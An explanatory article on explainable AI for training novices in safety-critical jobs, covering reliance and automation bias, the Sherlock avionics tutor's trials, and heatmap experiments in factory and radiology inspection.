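# Explainable AI that trains non-experts for safety-critical work

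## What these systems are meant to do, and how they are judged

Explainable AI gives reasons for its outputs. Some explainable systems serve novices, people who are doing or learning a task without the training that normally qualifies someone for it. The work is often safety-critical, meaning a wrong decision can injure or kill people or cause serious damage. Designers usually want novices to make good decisions with the system and eventually to do the work without it.

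A technician in the second week of a job at a chemical plant might hear an alarm because the pressure in a tank is falling. The cause could be a leak, a stuck valve or a faulty sensor, and each calls for a different response. An experienced colleague would probably recognise the pattern, but the newcomer has a written procedure and an AI that shows "stuck valve" as the likely cause, with the readings that point to it. If the newcomer frees the valve and the pressure recovers, the system has been useful, but this doesn't show whether the newcomer could find the next stuck valve without the AI.

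*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant in which a support panel shows the operator the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounds, and a short version of the procedure to follow. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 volunteers with a mean age of 25, mostly junior engineers, handled alarms in a similar simulated control room. They worked in four groups of 23, each with a different level of support, and the group with the most support had an AI.

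### Why there is demand

The clearest numbers come from aircraft maintenance. In its *Pilot and Technician Outlook 2026-2045* (2026), Boeing forecasts a need for 728,000 new technicians worldwide over 20 years and expects retirements to reduce the industry's capacity for mentoring. Training is also slow. Students take about 21 months to graduate from a certificated school, according to *High School Aviation Maintenance Programs* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. People who learn on the job need 18 months of experience to test for either the airframe or the engine rating, and 30 months for both.

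Teachers are scarce too. Enrolment at US aviation maintenance schools rose 9.5% in 2024 while the number of instructors stayed flat, according to the *Pipeline Report* (2025) by ATEC, an association of those schools and the firms that hire their graduates. More than 90% of the schools said pay made it hard to recruit or keep faculty. Bloomberg Government's *America's New Air Traffic Control Crisis* (2025) reported a similar shortage at the US academy for air traffic controllers. Its teachers, mostly retired controllers in their sixties, increasingly had to work from 7 a.m. to midnight.

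Emergencies do the most harm, but they happen too rarely for anyone to learn to handle them by experience. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) investigated a fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, where operators faced 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours. Two workers opened a vessel to drain it, possibly believing that it held a mixture of amine and water. It held naphtha, a flammable liquid, which formed a vapour cloud and ignited. Both workers died, and the fire caused about $597 million in damage. Naphtha had begun to fill the same vessel once before, three years earlier. Someone could work at such a plant for years and meet that situation once or never, whereas a simulator can present it every week. Any AI adviser must also avoid adding to operators' overload, since the operators at Toledo already had more messages than they could handle.

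### The design goals

These systems obviously need to give correct advice. To show that a system does, developers need to test it on cases with known answers from the setting where the novice will work. They also need to count dangerous errors separately, because a system that is right 95% of the time could still miss every instance of the one fault that causes fires.

A correct recommendation can come with a false explanation. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes decision accuracy (whether the answer is right) from explanation accuracy (whether the stated reason reflects how the system reached it), which many researchers call faithfulness. Suppose the AI diagnoses a stuck valve mostly because that model of valve dominates its training data, and then cites pressure readings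 as its reason. The technician fixes the fault but learns something false about how to diagnose it. One way to check faithfulness is to alter the readings the explanation cites and see whether the output changes.

A novice must also be able to use the explanation. Phillips and colleagues call this property "meaningful" and tie it to the particular recipient, since prior knowledge affects what people understand and their needs change as they gain experience. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. In that study, clinicians who kept the final decision used explanations to check the AI. A novice may know too little to do this. *SuSi-RAG* (2026), on equipment maintenance, describes how experienced engineers draw on long practice, while junior colleagues can struggle to identify root causes. Novices who see the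 explanation should catch more wrong recommendations, or diagnose better, than novices who see the recommendation alone, and their performance should be measured because their saying that the explanation was clear is weak evidence.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A test of it therefore has to include enough wrong outputs to give a stable estimate of how often people reject them. Lasting learning needs a separate test in which the novice works alone, some time after the training has ended.

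Phillips and colleagues use a bird classifier to illustrate the two parts of stated uncertainty. The classifier should report that it finds no bird in a picture of an apple, and that a blurry picture contains a bird but is too poor to identify the species. If a system displays probabilities, developers can check, for example, whether about nine in ten of the diagnoses it marks as 90% likely prove right.

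Finally, novices need to know when to call an expert. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, has operators respond to alarms themselves. They pass the problem to technicians when an alarm's frequency, timing or context suggests an equipment problem. A training system meets this goal if novices hand over the cases that need an expert and handle most of the others themselves.

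These goals conflict. A full account of an AI's processing may be accurate but useless to a beginner, while a simple one may leave out something important. Phillips and colleagues discuss the alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It explains almost nothing, but it suits its purpose because people have to move at once. Generous referral also has a drawback, because a novice who passes every hard case to an expert gets no practice with hard cases.

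The sharpest conflict is between resolving an emergency quickly and training the technician. Showing the technician the answer is the quickest way to restore the pressure in the tank, but it gives them no practice in diagnosis, the skill they are meant to learn. The system could instead withhold its recommendation until the technician has committed to a cause. The technician would then get practice and have an independent view to compare with the AI's, but the pressure would keep falling for several more minutes. Alternatively, the system could give the answer during the emergency, and the technician could rehearse the reasoning afterwards on a simulator or a replay. This requires setting aside time, which is hard to find because of the same staff shortage that created the demand for the AI.

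### Forms of explanation

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles on user studies and describe visual, verbal and analytic formats, the last of these built on numbers and charts. They also sort explanations by the question that a user might ask, such as "why", "why not" or "what if". Five forms matter most for training novices:

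- A factor list shows which inputs pushed the output one way or the other, often with weights that developers compute as Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit.
- A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, such as a patch of an X-ray.
- A rule gives a condition and a conclusion, for instance "if pressure falls while flow stays constant, suspect the sensor".
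- A contrast gives the reason for X rather than Y: a stuck valve rather than a leak, because the pressure downstream has not changed.
- Worked feedback addresses the learner's own actions, for example by pointing out that the test the learner just ran could not have told the two faults apart.

Factor lists and heatmaps explain the AI's output, while worked feedback addresses the task and the learner. Rules and contrasts can do either, depending on whether they describe the AI model or the machine involved in the task. An explanation of an output is easily mistaken for a lesson. *On the Role of Domain Experts in Creating Effective Tutoring Systems* (Sreedharan, Sikes and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with a photograph of a wasp. A heatmap marks the part of the insect that led the AI to classify it as a wasp, and another method identifies "pinched-waist" as a concept that influenced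 the decision. An entomologist can use either to confirm that the AI relied on the right feature, but neither teaches a learner to recognise a wasp if they don't know what a pinched waist is or can't see one.

Their remedy is to have experts write a list of identification rules in terms that the AI can detect. When the AI classifies a photograph, the system finds a rule that the photograph illustrates and shows it to the learner, with the relevant feature marked in the photograph. The system also tracks its uncertainty about the label and the feature, to avoid teaching from a mistake. They did not test the proposal on learners. In this design, the teaching content comes from the experts' rules, and the AI finds an example.

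### Reliance, trust and automation bias

Trust is the user's attitude to a system, trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust, and reliance is whether the user accepts its recommendations. People may trust a poor system or have to rely on one they distrust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue from a review of 22 experiments that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of the experiments used novices, but mostly in education, business or leisure tasks where mistakes don't put anyone in danger.

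Over-reliance is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. If a technician makes 100 decisions, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right in 80 of them, the technician can under-rely on it in those 80 and over-rely on it in the other 20.

| | Technician accepts | Technician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
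| AI wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

There are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one. The technician is therefore correct 76 + 6 = 82 times, slightly more often than the AI alone. Under-reliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Over-reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The technician follows most of the AI's mistakes, but the 82% accuracy doesn't show this.

A second technician might accept 66 of the 80 right answers and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones. That also makes 82 correct decisions, with 17.5% under-reliance and 20% over-reliance. Suppose the AI is then used on unfamiliar equipment and gets only 60 of 100 answers right, while both technicians accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The first technician drops to 69 correct decisions (57 + 12) and the second stays at about 81 or 82 (49.5 + 32), a difference that could not be predicted from their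 original scores of 82.

Extra information can make people follow an AI's advice more often without helping them spot its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on the car's specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, but people who could see that they agreed followed it more often. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions.

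Some researchers define over-reliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when the user's first answer was right, the AI's was wrong, and the user switched. In perhaps 8 of the first technician's 14 bad acceptances, the technician had already made the same mistake. That would leave 6 switches out of 12 initially correct answers, a rate of 50%. To compute this rate, experimenters must record the user's answer before showing the AI's recommendation, which changes the task by making people think first.

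For answers on a scale, researchers often use the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees the AI's figure of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. This measures how far the pathologist moved towards the AI's figure, but not whether they were right to move.

Automation bias is the tendency to treat automated output as a substitute for one's own checking. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they adopt a wrong output. Experts are also susceptible. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate tumour cell percentages alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI. In about 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a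 correct estimate for a wrong one after seeing the AI's figure. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger, which is a concern for emergencies. More experienced experts depended less on the AI.

It is less clear why novices should be more prone to automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on easy identification tasks where the AI gave wrong advice. The predicted chance of following that advice was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing their own kind of work, whereas five of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the answers. The survey suggests that these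 workers had no incentive to check the advice. That may be so, but the experts also knew more, and these comparisons cannot separate the effects of motive and knowledge. If knowledge is what protects people, a new technician beside a leaking tank will still be at risk, despite having a strong motive to check the AI's advice.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, and disregard or override them, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 14 does not require overseers to be able to do the task without the system.

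### Testing whether anyone has learned

Assisted performance is how well someone does while the AI is available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does after it is taken away. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, experts worked alone and then with the AI, which shows how the AI changed their estimates. The experiment did not set out to measure learning, and it cannot show whether the experts learned anything because it did not test them alone again afterwards.

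Suppose a group of new technicians correctly diagnoses 60 of 100 simulated faults before training, and 82 with the AI. Their instructor then removes the AI and gives them 100 new faults of equal difficulty. A score of 61 would mean that nearly all of the gain had depended on having the AI. A score of 75 would mean that the technicians had improved, though perhaps only because they had spent hours practising. To find out, the instructor needs a second group that practises for the same time without the AI. If the second group improves from 60 to 66, the AI probably helped the first group learn. If it improves to 78, the AI hindered the first group's learning, even though it raised their scores while they were using it.

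A test on the last day of training can also overstate what people have learned. Measuring retention, how much of the skill remains after a delay, requires another unassisted test weeks or months later. Measuring transfer, the use of the skill on a new, harder or real task, requires faults that did not appear in training. People who could already do the job may experience deskilling, the loss of a skill through relying on a system, which would show up as an unassisted score below their starting score. Transfer is the hardest of these to test in safety-critical work. Trainers cannot start a refinery fire to test new operators, so they have to use a simulator, and a good score there does not show whether the skill carries over to the plant.

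## Sherlock, a tutor for aircraft electronics technicians

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for bacterial infections. It used several hundred if-then rules that the researchers had written with physicians, and a doctor could ask to see the rules behind a conclusion. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected that seeing such rules would make both experts and non-experts more willing to accept a program's advice. William Clancey then tried to teach medical students by showing them the rules. He built GUIDON, a tutoring program that kept MYCIN's rules unchanged and added knowledge about how to teach, and found that seeing the rules helped students surprisingly little.

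One of the simplest rules, which stopped MYCIN from recommending the antibiotic tetracycline for a child under seven, shows why. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why this rule was so hard to understand. The rule gives a condition and a conclusion but leaves out the cause, which is that tetracycline binds to calcium in developing teeth and stains them permanently. A student who doesn't know this can't judge, as a doctor could, that stained teeth are the lesser harm when tetracycline is the only drug likely to cure a dangerous infection. The rule also leaves out strategy, such as which infections to consider first and what to ask to tell them apart.

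The list of rules was a faithful explanation, because those rules produced MYCIN's output, but it was a poor lesson. Clancey later developed NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN that separated the diagnostic procedure from the medical facts so that a tutor could teach the procedure. In the 1970s, his team had thought of the reasons people attach to rules as objective documentation that the rules were correct. By 1993, Clancey saw them as a record of why someone had written a rule, which helps people revise it later but doesn't prove it correct.

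### Why the Air Force wanted a tutor

Alan Lesgold's group at the University of Pittsburgh built Sherlock in the 1980s for US Air Force technicians who repair the electronics, or avionics, of the F-15 fighter. When a unit on the aircraft seems faulty, the crew removes it and sends it to a repair shop. Technicians there connect it to a large test station through cables known as the test package. The station sends it the signals it would receive in the aircraft and measures the unit's output. If a test fails, the fault could be in the unit, the test package or the station, and technicians can see very little of what the station does.

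*Sherlock 2*, by Katz, Lesgold and colleagues, traces the Air Force's interest to budget cuts and a shrinking pool of recruits. Parker's *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* adds that the repair shops' first priority was to keep aircraft flying, so the most experienced technicians usually took the hard faults and beginners got little practice with them.

The Air Force had already tried giving technicians step-by-step procedures and machines that diagnosed their own faults. Parker, who worked at the Air Force laboratory that sponsored Sherlock, thought that the designers of these aids could not foresee every fault, and that technicians who relied on them gained "a false sense of security" and failed to develop the expertise they would need for faults the aids didn't cover. Sherlock was meant to reduce that reliance, and it gave advice only on simulated repairs.

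### Getting the knowledge out of experts

Before the tutor was written, researchers observed and interviewed technicians of different skill levels as they worked on realistic faults. Hundreds took part over the life of the project. The Air Force laboratory's interview method, PARI, is named for what the interviewer recorded at each step: the precursor (the technician's reason for acting), the action, the result, and the technician's interpretation of the result. MYCIN's rules lacked these reasons and interpretations.

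Gott (1995), in *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs*, divides the expertise that emerged into three parts. System knowledge is knowing how the equipment works, and procedures are the steps for tasks such as measuring a voltage. Strategy, which governs the other two, is deciding what to do next, given the time and effort each option would take and what it might reveal. Earlier training had usually taught procedures alone, or electronic theory with no equipment to try it on. The researchers first tested their approach with human tutors and a graded series of realistic faults. According to *Tutoring electronic troubleshooting in a simulated maintenance work environment*, apprentices' troubleshooting improved significantly.

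### How the tutor worked

Sherlock 1 gave every learner the same 34 troubleshooting problems in the same order. The screen showed the front panels of the test station, and the learner could operate the controls, pick test points on a circuit diagram, take measurements and replace parts. The designers had stored the reading for each measurement in advance rather than building a working model of the circuits.

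Sherlock gave help mainly when the learner asked for it. Each hint matched what the learner was doing at that moment, such as choosing where to measure or interpreting a reading. There were up to five levels of hint, from a recap of the plan so far to detailed instructions for the next action. The program interrupted in only a few situations, such as when a learner didn't switch off a hazardous voltage before pulling out a circuit card, or investigated equipment that had played no part in the failed test.

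Sherlock 1 had a weak model of the learner. It assessed each solution and pointed out strengths and weaknesses afterwards, but it did not use that assessment to choose the next problem. It also could not diagnose a learner's difficulty well enough to decide how much help to give, so learners chose how much help to get.

Sherlock 2 replaced the stored readings with simulated circuits. Programmers could define once what a broken wire does to a resistance reading, and the definition then applied to every circuit in the program. Because the program could calculate what a reading should be, it had a firmer basis for judging a learner's steps. It also estimated the learner's mastery of each skill as probabilities over several levels and revised the estimate as the learner worked.

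A problem in Sherlock 2 might run as follows, if the hidden fault is a broken wire in the test package:

1. The screen reports that a unit has arrived from the flight line with no visible damage, and that the unit is already connected to the station. The learner runs the tests in the technical manual until one fails.
2. The manual suggests replacing a part. The learner does so and repeats the test, which fails again. Parker notes that the manual's fix rarely worked in Sherlock's problems, as in the real shop.
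3. The learner now has to work out which components the failed test used. The signal starts in one drawer of the station and passes through a routing device and the test package to the unit. The unit's response returns to the station, where another drawer measures it.
4. Unsure where to begin, the learner asks for a hint and gets a recap. A more explicit hint suggests checking the signal partway along the path.
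5. The voltage is correct where the signal leaves the station but missing where it should enter the unit. The fault must lie between those points, in the test package.
6. The learner switches off the power and measures the resistance of the wire that should carry the signal. The meter shows infinite resistance, which means that the wire is broken. After replacing it, the learner repeats the failed test, and it passes.

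Sherlock 2 then took learners through a review that replayed their steps, showed them beside an expert's solution, and let them open a fuller version of that solution with the expert's reasons for each action. Learners also had to criticise their own solution using the principles of good troubleshooting, and the program compared this criticism with its own. Someone who had replaced three working parts before taking a measurement could see that the expert measured first and read why. The AI debriefing of emergency calls, described later, also gives feedback after the event.

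### The trials

Parker reports the trial of Sherlock 1 with 32 beginning and intermediate technicians at two F-15 bases. Researchers ranked them by a pretest, matched them in pairs within each base and randomly assigned one member of each pair to the tutor. The 16 tutored technicians spent an average of 20 hours on Sherlock over about three weeks, while the other 16 continued their usual on-the-job training.

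The main measure was a verbal troubleshooting test, in which technicians talked through how they would find a fault. They took it without the tutor, and the examiners did not know who had used Sherlock. Shute (1991), in *Meta-Evaluation of Four Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, reports that the tutored group averaged 56.9 before training and the control group 53.4, a difference that was not significant. After training, the tutored group averaged 79.0 and the control group 58.9. The 20-point gap is 1.02 times the standard deviation of the control group's scores, a large effect for any kind of teaching. Five to six months later, the tutored group still scored about 15 points higher.

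Gott's trial of Sherlock 2 involved 54 technicians at three bases. Eighteen used the tutor and 23 served as controls; these two groups together averaged 33 months' experience. The other 13 were "masters", who averaged more than ten years. The technicians took verbal and written tests on the familiar equipment. To measure transfer, they also took tests on an unfamiliar test station that the researchers called Frankenstation.

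| Average score after training | Control | Tutored | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar station, first verbal test | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Familiar station, second verbal test | 58 | 91 | 86 |
| Familiar station, written test | 75 | 87 | 86 |
| Frankenstation, verbal test | 55 | 82 | 91 |
| Frankenstation, written test | 72 | 80 | 88 |

The tutored group scored significantly higher than the controls on every test. They also outscored the masters on the familiar station, though the masters did better on Frankenstation. On the first verbal test, the standard deviation was 5 points among the tutored technicians and 37 among the controls, so tutoring seems to have left very few people far behind. That may matter more than a higher average in safety-critical work. However, the verbal tests contained only three problems after training, so one unlucky choice of fault could have affected the results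 considerably. Gott's team added the written tests partly for this reason.

Gott reports effects of 0.76 to 1.27 standard deviations. Gott and Shute calculated their effects differently, so these figures don't mean that Sherlock 2 taught better than Sherlock 1. With Shute's formula, which divides by the control group's standard deviation, the largest of Gott's effects falls to 0.97.

Gott's team also examined how the technicians approached the verbal problems. The tutored group replaced far fewer parts without first confirming that they were faulty, and took more voltage measurements, which are harder to carry out and interpret. They did better on six of the seven troubleshooting principles examined. The exception was safety, where the two groups did not differ significantly in unsafe actions. Perhaps unsafe actions were too rare in both groups for a difference to appear, or perhaps people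 learn less caution on a simulator, where a live circuit can't hurt them.

Neither trial can show which part of the tutor produced the benefit. Gott thought that the review after each problem added a great deal, but the study did not compare the tutor with and without it. The controls did ordinary work, in which difficult faults are rare and come up at random, while the tutored technicians practised on one difficult fault after another. Much of the benefit could have come from that practice alone. A third group that practised on the same simulated faults without hints or review would have helped to settle this.

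### Is 20 hours worth four years?

Shute writes that the average gain from 20 hours with Sherlock was "equivalent to almost four years of experience". This is probably the best-known claim about the system. It is based on a comparison with skilled technicians who took the same verbal test without having used the tutor. They averaged 114 months in the job and scored 82.2, while the tutored technicians averaged 28 months and scored 79.0. The difference in experience is 86 months, or just over seven years, so the four-year figure must come from some other calculation.

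Shute doesn't show the working, but a rough reconstruction comes close. Before training, the 32 trial participants averaged about 55 points and 32.5 months of experience. The skilled group scored about 27 points more and had 81.5 more months. If skill grows in a straight line, a year in the job is worth about four points:

27 ÷ 81.5 × 12 ≈ 4 points a year

The tutored group gained 22.1 points and the control group 5.5. The difference of 16.6 points would take a little over four years to acquire at that rate.

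This measure gives strange results elsewhere in the same trial. The control group's gain of 5.5 points would equal well over a year's experience, acquired in about three weeks of ordinary work. That group also began with nine months more experience than the tutored group but a slightly lower score. In the trial of Sherlock 2, the tutored technicians outscored people with ten years in the job, but that doesn't mean the tutor had taught them everything those people knew.

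Part of the problem is that the skilled group were different people, not the same beginners followed for years. Technicians who leave the Air Force early may differ from those who stay. Skill may also grow quickly at first and then level off, so a few points near the top of the scale could correspond to many years of experience. The test covered what Sherlock taught, while experienced technicians had spent their years learning the rest of the job as well. It would be fairer to claim that about 20 hours of concentrated practice with coaching brought novices close to experienced technicians on one difficult part of the job, and that most of their lead over other novices lasted at least five months.

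### What it cost, and why few others followed

Sherlock took a lot of labour to build. The research programme behind it ran for more than ten years, and three senior technicians left the flight line's repair shops to work with the scientists as subject experts. Lajoie, Eggan and Lesgold call the tutor "a massive undertaking" in *Instructional Strategies for a Coached Practice Environment* (1988). Drawing every front panel in every configuration took a long time, so the developers of Sherlock 2 used video images of the real equipment.

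Sherlock 1 was also hard to deploy because it ran on specialised Xerox computers that repair shops did not have. The developers had to rebuild it for ordinary PCs with a video disc player attached. They also wanted Air Force staff to be able to maintain it, which is partly why they chose video, a medium the service's course designers already used.

Tactical Air Command, which employed the technicians, gave the project high-level support after the first trial. But all this work had produced a tutor for only one kind of test station, and a different job would have needed its own expert interviews, problems and hints. Later tools reduced the programming needed to build a tutor. Aleven, McLaren and colleagues (2014) describe software that lets an author build a tutor by demonstrating solutions, which the tutor then compares with a learner's steps. They report that it made development four to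 eight times more cost-effective than earlier estimates had suggested for such tutors. But the software doesn't supply the expertise or a simulation of the equipment.

Ramachandran, Jensen and colleagues (2018), most of them from a company that builds tutoring systems, describe a troubleshooting tutor for the US Navy's computer support staff. They name affordability, quality control and user acceptance among the questions that still affected whether organisations would adopt such systems nearly three decades after Sherlock's first trial.

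Language models remove some of these obstacles. They can write much of the program, draft new fault scenarios, phrase a hint in several ways and answer questions that learners ask in their own words, which Sherlock's menus could not do. Suitable computers are also widely available now. But a model can't extract expert knowledge from documents that don't contain it. The problems Sherlock set began where the technical manual's advice failed, and a model that works from manuals, as many current maintenance assistants do, could fail at the same point. Someone still has to interview the people who know what to do next, even if a model helps with the interviews and writes them up.

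Sherlock largely avoided giving learners mistaken hints because its designers chose each fault, knew the answer, and could check the hints in advance. A language model that generates hints during a lesson may introduce new mistakes, which a novice would struggle to notice. The program could check each hint against a simulated circuit. For example, before telling the learner to expect a voltage at some point, it would confirm that the simulation produces one there. This works only if the simulation matches the real station, so a technician who knows the equipment would have to recheck the simulation whenever the equipment changed.

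## Factory inspectors helped by heatmaps

Sherlock's designers chose every fault and knew every answer, but an AI that inspects products in a factory sometimes makes mistakes that the inspector has to notice. Heatmaps are supposed to help inspectors notice them. Researchers can test whether heatmaps improve decisions by giving two groups of inspectors the same AI and showing the heatmaps to only one group.

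Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested heatmaps in two experiments, one with workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland and one with radiologists in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and both groups made better decisions with heatmaps. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated a chocolate factory and also found a benefit on average. But when the highlight was in the wrong place, people missed many faults they would have found without it.

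### How a heatmap is made

The AI in the Siemens experiment looked for missing, wrong or faulty components in photographs of printed circuit boards. Senoner and colleagues describe how it did this:

1. The developers collected 200 photographs of good boards, 50 for each of four types. They didn't need examples of defects, so the AI could flag a kind of defect that nobody had seen before.
2. The program compared each new photograph with the photographs of good boards. It used a standard measure of how similar two images are in structure, because simply subtracting one image from the other would give every pixel equal weight.
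3. It converted the similarity into a quality score from 0 to 100. A score below 90 suggested a defect.
4. To make the heatmap, it scored each pixel by how much it differed from the same place on a good board.
5. It coloured large differences yellow, orange or red and small ones blue, and laid the colours over the photograph.

If a component is missing, the bare patch should show up as a bright area on the heatmap. The worker can then look at the same spot on a reference photograph of a good board, which Siemens inspectors normally have on their screens.

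For the X-rays, the researchers used a neural network that had learned from 224,316 chest images to recognise ten findings, including lung lesions. They made its heatmaps with Grad-CAM, the most common method in this field. Inside the network, an image becomes a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some pattern that the network has learned. Grad-CAM calculates how much the lesion score would change if the values in a grid rose slightly, and uses the average as that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values:

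heat at a location = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here A₁ is the first grid's value at that location and w₁ is its weight. Finally, the program stretches the result to the size of the X-ray. The grids are coarse, so the map shows blurry patches.

A Grad-CAM map shows which parts of an image the network relied on, but not what it classified them as. A red patch over a rib could mean that the network detected a lesion behind the rib or that it misclassified the rib as a lesion. The map can also be wrong when the AI's answer is right. Müller and colleagues note that different methods can produce strikingly different heatmaps for the same AI, so a heatmap isn't necessarily a faithful explanation.

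*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, describes several common ways people also misread heatmaps. They tend to infer that the AI is correct when a map highlights an informative part of the image, and they may overlook something important if the map leaves it out. In one study, people with heatmaps could not always tell whether an AI had classified a picture by its content or by a caption printed on it.

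### Factory workers and radiologists

The Siemens experiment took place in 2021 with the 56 workers available on one shift. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 boards, 28 of them defective. Senoner and colleagues excluded six workers who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 had an average of almost 14 years' experience and made 9,600 decisions in total. Of these workers, 22 were randomly assigned to see only the quality score and 26 to see the score and the heatmap. The researchers told everyone that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did.

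A worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time, so the main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards approved. The AI alone rejected 26 of the 28 defective boards and approved 169 of the 172 good ones, a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

The 113 radiologists did a similar task online in 2024. Each looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays, seven of which contained at least one, giving 5,650 decisions in total. Their AI was weaker, with a balanced accuracy of 82.2%. It found five of the seven images with lesions and correctly cleared 40 of the other 43.

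| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Rejected the AI's output when it was right | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Accepted the AI's output when it was wrong | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

In the factory, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with only the score missed an average of about five of the 28 defective boards and rejected about eight good ones. Workers with the heatmap missed an average of two defective boards and rejected fewer than one good board. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

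Most of this gain came from workers overruling the AI less often when it was right. Workers who saw only the score overruled the AI on about 13 of the 195 boards it had classified correctly, and so did worse than the AI would have done alone. Workers who also saw the heatmap overruled it on about three. Presumably, a worker who saw a low score but no obvious defect often concluded that the AI was wrong, whereas the heatmap showed them where to look.

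The evidence that heatmaps helped workers catch the AI's mistakes is much weaker, because the AI made only five. The percentages imply that workers with only the score accepted a wrong output 15 times out of 110, and workers with the heatmap did so 4 times out of 130. The difference is large, but it comes from the same five boards, and the heatmap may have been unusually helpful on those. For instance, a small defect might have barely lowered the overall score but still shown up as a bright spot.

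Senoner and colleagues had predicted that heatmaps would also help people overrule the AI when it was wrong, but the radiologists did this slightly less often with heatmaps than without. Their balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3) with the heatmaps, though they found no more lesions. The whole gain came from fewer false alarms in healthy patients. Radiologists wrongly reported a lesion in about 32% of the clear X-rays when they saw only the score, and in about 23% when they also saw the heatmap.

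The heatmap also helped non-experts. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, it raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points (2.8 to 9.7) and the share of defects found by 11.3 points. This is probably because checking a bright patch against a picture of a good board takes little knowledge of electronics. A novice can't check a diagnosis such as a stuck valve in the same way.

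It is less clear that the explanation itself helped the workers. Unlike the score, the heatmap showed them where the suspected defect was. A plain arrow might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not test one.

### When the highlight is in the wrong place

Every worker in the Siemens heatmap group saw the same maps, so the experiment can't show the effect of less accurate maps. Müller and colleagues controlled the accuracy of the highlights by simulating the AI and placing them by hand. Their participants, mostly students, looked at pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one was faulty. Before each picture, a message gave the AI's verdict on the mould. In half the trials with AI support, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The researchers used a box partly because a heatmap can cover what it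 highlights.

There were two experiments with 30 people each. The second used only fractures, the hardest type of fault to see, and produced these error rates:

| Mould | AI's verdict | Position of the box, if shown | Errors without box | Errors with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | On the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Faulty | Faulty | On an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Faulty | Okay | No box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
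| Intact | Faulty | On an intact bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Intact | Okay | No box | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. A correct box almost eliminated errors, while a misplaced one nearly doubled them. The first experiment, which included easier faults, showed the same pattern with smaller effects: a correct box reduced errors from 19.3% to 5.0%, and a misplaced one increased them from 17.2% to 27.4%.

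When the box was misplaced, the AI's verdict was still right, so anyone who accepted it would have made no errors. Participants instead seem to have checked the box, found good chocolate inside, and concluded that the whole mould was fine. They under-relied on the verdict because they trusted the highlight too much. A test that measured only blind agreement with the AI would have missed this problem.

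Müller and colleagues used an eye tracker to find out how the errors arose. In the second experiment, participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds when the box was misplaced and 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the actual fault in 54% of trials with a misplaced box, compared with 75% without a box. So they often missed the fault because they never saw it, not because they judged it harmless. Few people stopped searching altogether, and the amount of searching varied gradually from person to person.

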